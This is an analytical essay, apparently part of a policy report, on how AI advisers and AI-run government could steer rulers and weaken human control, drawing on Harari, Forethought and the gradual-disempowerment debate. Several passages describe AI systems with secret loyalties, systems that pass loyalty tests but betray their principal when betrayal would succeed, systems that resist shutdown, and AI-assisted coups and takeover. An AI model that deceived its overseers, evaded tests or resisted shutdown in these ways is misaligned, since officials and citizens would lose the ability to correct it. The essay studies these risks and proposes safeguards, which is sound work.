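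State ownership would also be expensive, and a small country might end up with a much weaker model than its companies use. The weaker model might sort letters well enough but miss gaps in a tax return that a better model had prepared. Several countries could share the cost, but each would then depend on the others to keep paying and to agree on how to train the model.

Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't switch that copy off, change it or read what officials ask it. The tax ministry could keep every version and compare them whenever its audit list changed. Outside researchers could look for hidden behaviour in the same model, which they usually can't do with a model that a government or company keeps private. They might still lack the training data, which developers often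 don't publish.

The government would still depend on somebody else to produce the next version, unless it could improve the model on its own. It would need engineers and a supply of computer chips, most of which come from abroad. Running the model on the ministry's own computers would stop the developer from sending it new orders directly, but the model would keep any secret loyalty to certain people that the developer had trained into it.

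Officials who control the government's copy of a model would have the most freedom if its weights were open. They could retrain it to drop any restriction, including one on mass surveillance, and the developer would probably never know. Hegseth would not have needed Anthropic's permission to use an open-weight model for any purpose he considered lawful, so any refusal would have had to come from inside the government.

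## Whether a ruler with fewer human checks is easier to steer

An official who removes a model's restrictions and dismisses staff who might refuse his orders can use his power more freely, but he has fewer people to tell him when the model is wrong. The leader of an AI-enabled coup would be an extreme case, with almost nobody to restrain him and AI systems doing almost everything for him. He could have more power over the public than any elected president and still have less effective control than a minister who has to defend her budget in parliament.

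### Harari's argument about dictators

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024), describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one place and one person makes the decisions. In a democracy, much of the information never passes through the capital, and companies, associations and individuals decide many things for themselves. His argument that AI threatens dictators more than democracies has four premises:

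1. A dictator learns about his country through few channels.
2. Whoever controls those channels can steer him, and through him the state.
3. An AI system could come to control them.
4. In a democracy, an AI system would have to steer many institutions to get the same result.

In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI system that learned to manipulate the US president might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". In *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, the Reddit user katxwoods quotes a passage from *Nexus* that compares this individual to the Roman emperor Tiberius.

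The Roman emperor Tiberius had a subordinate, Sejanus, who steered him. Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, and gave it a role in public security and civil administration. After Tiberius moved to the island of Capri with only a few companions in the year 26, Sejanus tried to control who had access to him. Five years later, according to the ancient historian Josephus, Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, told Tiberius that Sejanus was plotting against him. Tiberius had Sejanus executed. About 150 years later, another commander of the guard, Perennis, in effect ran the empire for the emperor Commodus, until a rival implicated him in a plot and Commodus had him killed.

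These cases support the claim that a single subordinate can steer a ruler for years. But both emperors quickly got rid of the subordinate once a warning from someone else reached them. A ruler whose AI systems read his letters and screened his visitors might never receive such a warning. Even if he did, he could switch the systems off only if he had another way to run the country.

Harari also points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. This shows that emperors had most reason to fear their subordinates, but it doesn't show that emperors were easier to steer than elected leaders, who also have advisers and relatives.

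Many dictators know about the danger and keep several sources of information. According to *Nexus* (2025), Barcelona City Council's review of his book, Harari himself describes totalitarian regimes as resting on the state, the party and the secret police. Each of these can report on the other two. Harari's first premise is therefore doubtful for a careful dictator with human staff, but more plausible if one AI system does the work of all three.

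A dictator would have a good reason to allow that. Harari argues that the Soviet economy failed partly because the people at the centre could not process all the information they collected. AI systems might be able to process it, so a dictator could centralise more than before and get better results, at least for a while. But Harari notes that the systems would still make mistakes, and nobody would be in a position to correct them.

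He thinks a paranoid ruler would be very easy for an AI system to manipulate. The persuasion experiments give this some support, but their subjects were volunteers, and no one has run such experiments on dictators. katxwoods asks whether dictators are unusually good at fooling themselves about what they can control, or unusually afraid of losing control. A frightened dictator might refuse to let any AI system near his government. Or he might trust an AI system more than his generals, because it has no family or army of its own.

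### Steering by a system that wants nothing

*Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes a thought experiment from the book. An AI system for surveillance and security warns a dictator that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. If he ignores the warning, he may die. If he has the minister killed, the system has in effect decided who serves in his government. He could set up a body to check such warnings, but a useful one would need expertise and independence, and it could then restrain him as well.

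The Barcelona review objects that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it doesn't have. It argues that AI is a tool that does nothing unless people set it a goal.

Even if that is right, the system in the thought experiment could steer the dictator just by making mistakes. Suppose he has 100 senior officials, one of whom is plotting. The system detects a plotter 90 percent of the time, but it also accuses 5 percent of innocent officials, so it will accuse about six people, about five of them innocent. The dictator may well arrest all six, because each has about a one in six chance of being the plotter, and that is too high for him to ignore. He will seldom discover his mistakes, since an official in prison can't prove that he would have stayed loyal. If this happened every year, after ten years he would have arrested nearly half of the original 100, and the rest would have learned not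 to question the system.

In the interview with Spotmedia, Harari gives Facebook in Myanmar as a real example of unintended harm. Facebook set its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site longer, and in 2016 and 2017 they promoted hateful videos there because those kept people watching. By his account, Facebook's research estimated that 53 percent of the videos people watched in Myanmar had started automatically. He argues that the hatred contributed to the violence against the Rohingya minority, along with many other things, including the army's decisions.

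The objection weakens the idea of a takeover, because a system without aims of its own wouldn't hide evidence of its errors or try to gain control of the army. Its mistakes would also help different people at different times, instead of always adding to its own influence. However, people around the system could still use it for their own aims. The head of the secret police could make it quicker to accuse his rivals, and the dictator would see only a warning that appeared to come from an impartial machine.

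### How many institutions an AI system would have to steer

Harari's claim that democracies are harder to steer depends on their institutions having separate sources of advice. Suppose an AI system has a 50 percent chance of steering each of five bodies, such as a president, a legislature, a supreme court, the state governors and the press. If the bodies are independent, its chance of steering all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If they all rely on the same model, they may all accept the same bad advice or all reject it, and the chance can approach 50 percent.

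It also depends on how many of them the system has to steer. An illegal seizure of power might need all five to go along with it. Other changes might need only three, and blocking a new law might need only one, because a legislature can refuse to pass it or a court can strike it down.

| Bodies the system has to steer | One dictator | Five independent bodies | Five bodies with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
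| All five | 50% | 3% | up to 50% |
| Any three | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any one | 50% | 97% | as low as 50% |

In a dictatorship, an AI system has to steer only the dictator. Having many institutions protects a country very well against changes that need everyone's consent, but it also makes it easier to block action. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a vote, as officials slowly hand over their work to AI. An AI supplier that wants this to continue needs only one institution to block a law against it, while a dictator who noticed the problem could order a stop immediately.

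The 50 percent figure is invented, and the real chance would differ from one body to another. If the chance of steering a paranoid dictator were 80 percent and the chance of steering each democratic body were only 20 percent, the chance of steering all five bodies would be about one in 3,000.

Partial overlap between the bodies already removes much of the protection. Suppose that in a fraction *s* of cases all five bodies rely on the same output and accept or reject it together, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance of steering all five is then

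0.5*s* + 0.03125(1 − *s*).

When *s* is 0.2, it is 12.5 percent, four times as high as with full independence. It is also 12.5 percent if each body has its own model but the legislature and the governors always follow the president, because only three independent judgements remain.

Harari points out that a government that controls the courts and the media can easily manipulate elections. A president who takes control of the courts and the press also reduces the number of bodies that an AI system, or the people behind it, would have to steer, though he may think he is freeing himself from his opponents. If his control is complete, steering the country is no harder than steering him.

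### Competent advisers and loyal ones

Rulers faced a similar problem with human advisers. In a model published in 2011 by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a dictator chooses a vizier, or chief adviser, who can stay loyal or change sides if an enemy tries to remove the dictator. A competent vizier serves the dictator better, but he is also better at judging when betrayal would benefit him. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is little use for precise forecasts.

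A simplified example with invented numbers shows the dictator's choice between a better-informed vizier and a less informed one. Suppose that one plot in five will succeed if the vizier joins it, and that the others will fail whatever he does. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to him, and joining a failed one is worth −10. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 from joining, so he stays loyal. A better-informed vizier joins the plots that will succeed. If there is a plot every ten years on average, hiring him adds 2 percentage points to the dictator's yearly risk of losing power. A dictator who values his position at ten years' income should hire the better-informed vizier only if doing so raises that income by more than a fifth.

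An AI adviser seems to spare a dictator the choice between competence and loyalty. If it reliably did what the dictator intended, it could be far more competent than any human adviser and still be loyal. The dictator could also test its loyalty by simulating plots.

But a system that secretly had other goals might recognise these tests, behave well in every simulation and betray the dictator in the one real case where betrayal would work. Its competence would then make it more dangerous, as with the human vizier. The dictator would also lose the threat of execution, which kept the less competent vizier loyal in the example. He could threaten to delete the system, but he would have little reason to expect that to work.

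The dictator also needs engineers to build and test the AI adviser. They must be good enough to find a secret loyalty in it, but engineers that good could also put one in. He therefore still has to choose between competence and loyalty when he hires them.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes a newer model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. The adviser in this model may try to replace the ruler, and the ruler can choose to have no adviser. An incompetent ruler may go without one because he would have to pay any capable adviser too much to prevent a coup. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man. Most rulers choose someone moderately able, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very competent ruler can have a very competent adviser, and Gehlbach cites Atatürk,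 who relied on İsmet İnönü in Turkey.

Among rulers who believed that AI systems had no ambitions, one like Amin would gain the most from using them, because he had no capable deputy before. But he would also be poor at judging the advice and would have nobody else to ask about it. The rulers with the strongest reason to adopt an AI adviser may therefore be the easiest to steer.

In the model, rulers also share less power when holding it is very profitable, because a deputy then has more to gain from a coup. Large revenues from AI could make power more profitable, giving a ruler more reason to replace his human deputies at the same time as he gains AI systems to replace them with.

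Dictators also need subordinates who know what not to take literally, and AI systems may lack that skill. The summary of *Nexus* on Pedro Doria's wiki gives the example of Russia, where the constitution promises free speech but the government censors its critics. People learn to live with the contradiction, but a chatbot trained on official texts might tell citizens they are free to criticise the war. The dictator could train it to follow the unwritten rules instead, but he would have to tell his engineers which official statements were false.

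### A coup with disloyal machines

Forethought argues that AI-enabled coups are possible whether or not people know how to align AI systems. If they do, a leader could use systems aligned to himself. If they don't, he might unknowingly use "deceptively misaligned" systems, which appear to obey him but have other goals. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves, and that a coup with obviously misaligned systems is less likely. A leader who screened his systems for loyalty would therefore keep the deceptive ones along with the loyal ones.

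A ruler may also ask AI systems which other AI systems would help him, as Forethought mentions. Their answers would be worth little if all these systems shared the same hidden goals.

The idea of a coup could even come from the adviser. In a fictional scenario released alongside the report, the head of a US government AI project fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He follows the advice, and combat robots eventually surround the White House on his orders. Although the story treats him as the one who takes power, he heard only one proposal, from one source, while he was afraid, and no colleague was there to suggest resigning or talking to Congress instead.

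In an online discussion of the report, commenters disagreed about what a successful coup would reveal about the AI systems that helped carry it out. One argued that it would be evidence that the systems were obedient. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader couldn't use them to oversee the systems and would have to trust the systems instead. That would give the systems an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves, so if they handed it to him, alignment was probably going well.

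Another commenter replied that misaligned systems might keep using people while they gathered more power. A leader who helped them take over a country might still be useful afterward because, for example, foreign governments might negotiate with a president but not with a machine. The first commenter accepted that this was possible, and wondered whether to call it a human takeover or an AI takeover if the systems were almost certain to end up in charge and the leader only thought he was. In this report's terms, he would have formal authority but would lack effective control wherever the systems' goals differed from his.

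If AI systems keep a ruler in office after a coup, that is some evidence that they are loyal, but its strength depends on how long disloyal systems would want to keep him. Suppose that before the coup he thought the systems were equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, and that loyal ones would certainly keep him in office. If disloyal systems had only a 10 percent chance of keeping him there for a year, then surviving the year should raise his confidence that his systems are loyal from 50 to 91 percent. If that chance were 80 percent, his confidence should rise only to 56 percent. Later years would be better evidence, because he would be less and less useful to disloyal systems, but by then he might be unable to act on any doubts.

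The commenters also disagreed about whether the danger from AI would be lower after a coup. A coup would probably end competition between AI projects inside the country, but rivalry with other countries could continue, along with the pressure to use new systems before testing them properly. The first commenter thought a country with a large lead might soon be able to end that rivalry too, but accepted that this wouldn't apply if the race was close.

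Loyalty to one person also makes impersonation more dangerous. If an army of AI systems obeys one man, a hacker who can convincingly pose as him can command the army. An order is much harder to fake if it needs approval from several officers who know each other and can check with one another.

### Separate systems for separate branches

Forethought recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from more than one provider. A country could go further and give the legislature and the courts their own AI systems and their own staff to test them. In the example with five bodies, the chance that all of them are steered would fall from about 50 percent to about 3 percent if they moved from one shared model to five fully independent ones.

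Buying five different models would not help much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The bodies would also need different information. If parliament's model read only the finance ministry's summaries, it would miss the same hospital debts as the ministry's model. Parliament would need the right to demand the original records and enough staff to go to the hospitals and ask.

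A parliament would also need its own budget and the freedom to choose its AI supplier. If the executive bought the systems for everyone, it could choose a model that suited it. Even a parliament with its own contract could be vulnerable, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much damage an executive can do to a company it dislikes. A president might also put his allies in charge of overseeing AI companies and call this protection against coups. It would protect him from coups by others, but it would also make it easier for him to stage one.

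In many countries the government controls a majority in parliament, and that majority could decide not to have parliament's experts check its own ministers. The opposition would therefore need the right to question the experts and publish their answers. An independent audit office could also check ministers if they couldn't dismiss its head.

Courts learn about a case mainly from the two sides. If the lawyers for both sides and the judge all used the same model, they might all miss the same argument. An appeal court could use a different model from the trial court and have its own experts examine important disagreements. This would help only in cases that somebody brought and could afford to appeal. Courts also take months to decide, while a government's AI systems may act every day, so judges would sometimes have to order a temporary stop before they knew who was right.

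Independent systems would make it more likely that at least one body was steered, which would matter if any one of them could block a decision. A country could deal with this by having different rules for expanding an AI system's powers and for suspending them. If all five bodies had to approve an expansion, the chance that the system could get one by steering them would be only about 3 percent. If any one body could order a suspension, the system would have to steer all five to prevent it, and the chance of that would be the same.

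These rules would cause needless suspensions. If each body wrongly suspended a system in 5 percent of years, about 23 percent of years would have at least one needless suspension. That might be acceptable for a new power, such as letting an AI system approve arrests. It would be much worse for a system that pays pensions, unless the government had kept another way to pay them.

A dictator could copy part of this arrangement by giving his party, his army and his secret police separate AI systems. He might get different warnings from each, and a mistake in one might not appear in the others. But somebody would have to tell him which system was right, and he would have to let that person disagree with him. If he punished officials who brought unwelcome news, they would soon learn which answer he preferred and stop showing him the others.

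## Whether trustworthy AI advisers would keep officials in control

If AI systems reliably told their users the truth, an official could ask them which policies were failing, whether anyone was carrying out her orders and whether she was losing control of the state. Several AI risk researchers think powerful people would ask such questions, and that some humans would therefore stay in charge.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt said he expects people to ask AI systems where each way of running a government or company would lead, and to choose another way if the answer is that all humans would lose power. Fabien Roger said in the same discussion that he expects politicians to know what the state's AI systems are causing, even if nobody can follow how they work, and to change any system with obviously bad results. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom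 Davidson argues that only a few dozen people run the dominant countries and AI companies, and that each of them would want to know about a coming loss of power.

On this view, officials can safely hand over decisions, because humans still choose the ends and the AI systems only find the means. Greenblatt thinks the important question is who gets to spend the profits. The argument has five premises:

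1. Honest and capable AI advisers exist, and they are aligned with the people who use them.
2. Officials have these advisers.
3. Officials listen to them.
4. Others carry out the orders that officials then give.
5. Rivalry doesn't force officials to ignore the advice.

### Getting an honest adviser

Davidson argues that AI systems that are at least roughly aligned but still somewhat unreliable might soon become good advisers. Companies could set millions of them to work on fixing their own flaws, at more than 100 times human speed. He accepts that the flaws could last if the systems weren't motivated to fix them, or if the flaws became harder to fix as systems became more capable.

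An official also needs evidence that her adviser is honest. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in an exchange with Greenblatt that such evidence will remain hard to get, and that people who skip the checks will get ahead of people who do them. Secret loyalties are hard to detect, which supports the first claim. An official who can't tell a sound adviser from a flawed one must either trust both or check everything they tell her, and checking takes up much of the time the adviser was supposed to save.

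An honest adviser may also not know whether relying on AI would weaken officials' control. Companies train AI systems for skills that sell, and the systems have little data from which to learn how a society slowly loses control of its institutions. An adviser might write an excellent tax law but be unable to predict how ten years of relying on AI advice would change the ministry.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his notes, he imagines developers who know how to make truthful systems but don't sell them, because truthful systems make the developers look bad, customers prefer flattery, and governments want systems that justify what they are already doing. The companies then convince themselves that their products are honest, so even their owners have no truthful adviser.

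He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the problem unlikely to do great damage. AI systems have to be truthful wherever users can check them, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. A company's staff would also want a truthful system and could keep one for internal use. An official in a rich country could probably get one too, since her government can commission a system instead of buying what consumers like. Officials in poorer countries might have to take what is on the market.

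### Knowing and doing nothing

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argued that because people don't want disasters to happen to them, an AI system could warn them and suggest what to do if they asked it about the future. But in the same discussion he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI system that serves people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. His example was Hugo Chávez, who as president of Venezuela could have consulted the best economists in the world. Byrnes thinks they would all have told him that price controls would hurt the country, and he sees no reason to expect a different result if the economists had been AI systems.

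Byrnes's other example is the American restrictions on COVID testing early in the pandemic. He doubts that anyone involved asked whether making tests illegal was a good idea. He suggests that junior officials asked what the standard procedure was, and senior ones asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An honest adviser could have answered both questions correctly without changing the result.

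Developers could instead train advisers to raise the questions that officials avoid, or to make officials wiser. Byrnes notes that such a system would change its users by design, so they would not fully control it. A minister might be grateful afterwards, but she would have to trust the developers' idea of wisdom, and they would be steering her even if they meant well.

Culture can also change people's goals. Kulveit objects that it largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence much richer people. He claims that anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, have influenced what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that people who adopt harmful ideas tend to lose influence. The second point is weaker for ideas that help a politician's career but harm everyone else.

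Another commenter compared the situation to climate change, where governments have detailed scientific reports about the danger and still do too little. AI companies likewise keep building systems that their own leaders consider dangerous, saying that a competitor would otherwise build them. Roger disagreed about climate change because he finds the reports less bleak. He also asked why the world is so prosperous if people are so bad at coordinating.

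Some examples support his view. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry could replace them at a bearable cost. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests, but it had other models to sell. So people do act on warnings, at least when they can afford to. An adviser can help by finding cheaper ways to act, but acting on some warnings will remain expensive.

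### Whose adviser is it?

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI systems for advice. Kulveit asked who "we" would be, because he expects the systems to serve institutions and thinks leaders often do too. A prime minister, for example, receives status and influence and protects the state's power in return, mostly without noticing the exchange. If Kulveit is right, the questions she thinks to ask her AI adviser are often ones that serve the state's interests.

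Kulveit imagines an official whose AI system politely confirms that humans are losing power and that only a massive reform of the government would stop it. The system offers mental health advice but says it can't help with the reform, because destabilising the government is illegal and other systems are monitoring it.

This objection is weaker for a minister with a majority in parliament, who can reform the government legally, than for her opponents or for citizens who want to organise a general strike. Protections against coups also conflict with helping citizens resist, because an AI system trained to put the law before a president could refuse to help people whose government has already made resistance illegal.

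Greenblatt replies that people who run organisations would see through this. He says it would be a "crazily disempowering move" for them to give control to an AI system aligned to a mission when it could have been aligned to them, and that almost all of them would be too sensible to do it. Shareholders, board members and politicians would also want the organisation's systems to at least be honest with them. He accepts that institutions may deceive many people, but finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their own organisations had deceived them.

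His reply assumes that someone faces a recognisable decision to give up control. The finance minister who accepted a morning summary, then draft budgets and then automatic payments never faced one. An honest adviser would probably have approved each step, since each saved time or money. To see where these steps were leading, she would have had to ask what the ministry would look like in eight years if she kept saying yes. At very little cost, a parliament could require ministers to ask that question every year and publish the answer.

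### A prime minister and an honest warning

Davidson asks for concrete examples in which people have strong incentives to let AI harm humans, because he finds the general argument hard to assess. Suppose automated metal refineries are polluting a country's drinking water. They employ hardly anyone but provide a tenth of the government's revenue. A year before an election, the prime minister asks her AI adviser why kidney disease is rising in three regions. The adviser, which is honest and aligned with her, answers that the refineries are almost certainly to blame and making them install filters would end the harm. But the filters would slow economic growth, and her chance of winning the election would fall from 55 to 40 percent.

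The adviser has already helped her greatly by raising the estimated chance that the refineries are responsible from 10 percent, her staff's figure, to 95 percent. If ending the harm is worth *H* to her and another term is worth *V*, she should act when *pH* is greater than 0.15*V*, where *p* is the chance that the refineries are responsible. Before the warning, she would have acted only if she valued ending the harm at one and a half terms in office. Now a sixth of a term is enough. If the adviser also finds a way to phase in the filters that lowers her chance of another term by only 5 percentage points, about a twentieth of a term is enough.

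A prime minister who cares less than that will still do nothing, and the adviser won't change her mind unless it tries to change her values. Even one who cares only about the victims may have reason to wait. Suppose terms last four years and her opponent would repeal the rule. If she acts now, people can expect 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 years of clean water by the end of the next term. If she waits until after the election, they can expect 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 years, so she should act now. But if the election were less than about seven months away, waiting would give them more. The adviser would have to tell her so, and the people drinking the water couldn't tell whether she was following sound advice or making an excuse.

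The adviser also can't make voters believe her. The refineries' owners can use their own AI systems to produce a well-written report that blames something else, and her opponent will quote it. Voters would need a source they trust more than either side, such as a university that has tested the water itself.

If she does pass the law, inspectors have to enter the refineries and courts have to impose fines. An AI adviser could draft the inspection plan and identify reports that looked false, but it would be of little use if the government had dismissed its inspectors and the refineries measured their own pollution.

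### When rivals ignore the warning

The refineries could also move to a neighbouring country with no such rule. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few powerful states could solve such problems, because they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish each other for cheating.

Suppose each of two countries gets 3 per term if both regulate the refineries, and 1 if neither does. If only one regulates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Each threatens to stop regulating for good if the other cheats. A leader who values the next term at a fraction *δ* of this one gains nothing by cheating as long as

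*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

A prime minister who cares only about her own time in office, and has a 40 percent chance of another term, has a *δ* of at most 0.4. She would cheat on the agreement even though her adviser had told her, correctly, that both countries would do better under it. A leader who cares about the country after she leaves would keep the agreement, and a leader whose parliament had made it hard to break might keep it too.

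Repetition doesn't help if one round settles the contest. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes a race in which each side wants the others to stop their AI systems so that it can win for good before stopping its own. The countries could agree to inspect each other's systems, but Davidson, arguing against his own position, says that one country's AI system couldn't verify another's without access to its code and training data. The country being inspected would refuse because the inspecting system might pass on its secrets.

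In the exchange with Greenblatt, the paper's defender described two competing groups of humans with AI systems. The first group tells its systems to make it as powerful as possible. The second does the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first group would win and that its humans would lose power.

Greenblatt thinks this depends on whether alignment is solved. If it is, the second group's systems can compete just as hard and leave the humans to decide what to do with the winnings, so its chance of winning is still nearly 50 percent. If it isn't, the second group has to stop and work on alignment. He supposes that its head start is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and that a month's delay gives it an even chance of success. It then wins with humans in charge in

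(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6

of cases. That is a bad result, but he would blame it on failed alignment instead of gradual disempowerment.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether safety sets a country back once or continually. A country that loses 5 percent once stays at 95 percent of the size it would have had. One that loses 5 percent every year relative to its rivals falls to half their size in about 14 years. If human control requires people to review important decisions, the loss recurs with every decision. Greenblatt answers that an aligned system can decide everything itself, so people review nothing and only spend the proceeds. This removes the loss, but people would then depend entirely on the adviser being aligned, because they would no longer be checking its decisions.

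Another commenter applied the same reasoning to companies. If one company spends $10,000 a month on a human and five AI workers, and its rival spends the same on ten AI workers, investors will choose the rival. Greenblatt accepts that people may lose their jobs this way, but says they could still own the company. He argues that feeding everyone costs only about 1 percent of world output, so a country that looked after its people would fall only slightly behind. As the commenter pointed out, feeding people is a low standard, but the cost of a good life would also shrink as a share of a fast-growing economy.

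### A representative for every citizen

Greenblatt's preferred remedy is to give everyone an aligned AI representative that would explain what is in their interest and help them use the power they have. *Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends such systems, but Kulveit thinks they would help only slightly, because states and companies would have AI representatives too.

Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that individuals now have 60 percent of the influence in society, and companies and states have 20 percent each. Suppose AI representatives make individuals twice as effective, while AI makes companies and states ten times as effective. The individuals' share would fall to 120 / (120 + 200 + 200), or about 23 percent, even though each person could do more than before. Without representatives, it would fall to 60 / 460, or about 13 percent. In this example, the representatives are well worth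 having, but they don't stop the decline.

He has two reasons to expect institutions to gain more. A company now relies on human brains, so someone who sues it faces, at worst, a team of very good lawyers. In future it could buy far more computing power than the person suing, and its AI system would be smarter. A company's systems can also work together towards one goal, while a million citizens' representatives each have a different one. A commenter countered that the representatives of people who share some values could coordinate much better than people do now, so citizens might find it easier to organise.

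One proposal is for the government to assign every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and have the representatives debate under fixed rules. That would remove the advantage of the rich. But a critic asked what would stop the government from requiring every representative to put its laws first and then rewriting those laws. The critic also asked what a representative could do for someone whose labour nobody needs, since it would have nothing to bargain with. That person would still have a vote, and the representative could help them use it well, if votes still counted.

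Kulveit concludes that representatives aren't enough, and that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. Advisers and representatives can make a responsive state work better, but in his view they can't replace one, so his answer to the adviser argument still depends on the political check.

### Losing control of machines that people can switch off

People who trust their advisers might also take comfort in being able to switch them off. GideonF assumes that researchers have solved this part of the problem, so that even very powerful systems can be built to shut down when asked and not try to prevent it. The systems also do roughly what their users want. GideonF asks how humans could still lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation for good, and lists eight ways, which fall into three groups:

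- **The people with the off switch.** Power might gather in very few of them. They might also give up the switch, because they think AI systems have a right to exist, trust them more than any human successor or fear that hackers would use it.
- **The AI systems and the rules around them.** Someone might later build a system that seeks power. The law might forbid switching systems off, or a culture produced mostly by AI might persuade people not to.
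- **The wider society.** Switching systems off might cost too much, organisations that ever did it might lose to those that never did, or people might never coordinate well enough to do it together.

Officials could lose control in any of these ways even with an honest adviser. The adviser could tell a president that a new law would make the country's AI systems impossible to switch off, and she might sign it anyway because her voters saw the systems as friends. The law could be very hard to repeal if it also gave AI systems votes, or if the constitution protected it from amendment.

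GideonF also describes how systems that resist shutdown could spread without anyone building them on purpose. Suppose that 10 of a government's 1,000 AI systems have a trait that happens to make shutdown fail. Each year, officials switch off a fifth of the others and replace them with copies of whatever is still running. The odds that a system has the trait rise by a quarter each year, and after about 21 years half of the systems have it. Officials could easily prevent this by copying only systems that pass a shutdown test. But they would have to think of the test and run it every year on systems that they might not be able to spare.

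The post summarises an early draft to collect criticism, and GideonF doesn't estimate how likely the eight paths are. In a comment, David Manheim objected that the post doesn't define the control humans are supposed to lose. Even today, most citizens of a democracy might want a company to turn off a data centre and be unable to make it happen quickly, because the law protects the company. Another commenter distinguished control over one's own affairs from control over everything, and suggested that humans could keep the first in a world run mostly by AI.

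Manheim's objection is a useful correction, since a majority that can't get its way at once has not lost political power. It can elect a new parliament, change the law and try again. The country would have lost the political check if the majority could win all those votes and still be unable to stop the AI systems, because nothing else could run the hospitals. The loss wouldn't have to be permanent, since thirty years would be long enough to do serious harm to most of the people who had voted against the systems.

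### Some people or most people

Greenblatt expects that "at least some people will keep power", even if institutions deceive many others, but he doesn't think a typical person should find that reassuring.

The claim that some people will keep power is much easier to defend than the claim that any particular official will. If each of the five premises had a 90 percent chance of holding for an official, independently of the others, her chance of keeping control would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With three such leaders, the chance that at least one would keep control is 93 percent. That second figure is too high if they all use the same flawed adviser or are caught in the same race. But the difference between the two figures shows why an argument that some people will keep power may do little to reassure the citizens of one country.

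A related argument about people who ignore their advisers relies on the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that humans with aligned AI can copy any strategy that misaligned AI might use to gain influence, and so keep roughly their initial share. A commenter in the discussion reasoned that if only 1 percent of people listened to good advice, human influence over the future might fall to a hundredth of what it could have been. This loss would happen only once, and the people who listened could then keep what remained.

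Following honest AI advice may protect people's wealth, because someone with 1 percent of the shares can invest them well and keep 1 percent. It doesn't work for votes because, as Davidson notes when arguing against his own view, a minority can't copy the strategy of winning a majority. If 49 percent of voters follow honest advice and 51 percent elect a government that hands everything over, the 49 percent may get nothing. Political power is therefore easier to lose all at once than property is, unless courts, regional governments or a strong opposition keep some of it out of the majority's hands.

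The concession supports the premise that officials can judge for themselves and get others to carry out their orders, but it gives no reason to think they will use their power to benefit people in general. An adviser aligned with a dictator would help him stay in power and would honestly tell him which groups he no longer needed. One commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically survive even if a single billionaire took over the earth and killed almost everyone else. Another called this disgusting. They were using different standards, and by the standard of the political check, that outcome would be a complete failure.

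Davidson suggests a way for most people to keep some economic power. The state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. People would then have their own incomes and would not need the government to vote for new payments every year. They would still depend on it to obey the law and protect their investments, because a government could confiscate a whole country's investments in one day. As one of Davidson's critics pointed out, someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses the pension might.

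### What would change their minds

Roger wants a simple story in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He asks, for instance, why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI. He also names three conditions he expects to hold: AI systems don't lie egregiously, they don't get strong legal rights before people are confident that they are aligned, and there is no global war that could destroy humanity. He agrees that any of these conditions would be hard to restore if it failed.

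A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions fully breaking down, because competition can make every company act in a harmful way that none could stop alone. The co-author expects the condition about legal rights to weaken first, as people leave more decisions to AI systems in practice. A country that let AI systems own property or run companies without human owners would therefore be evidence against Roger's argument. If AI systems did most of the work for decades while humans kept all the property and could still change how companies behaved, that would be evidence against the paper.

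Greenblatt would have to reconsider if safeguards still made AI systems much worse at their work even after researchers knew how to align them. Companies could measure this by building the same system with and without the safeguards and comparing how well each version performed. A gap that nearly disappeared within a few years would support his view, while one that returned with every new generation of systems would support his opponents.

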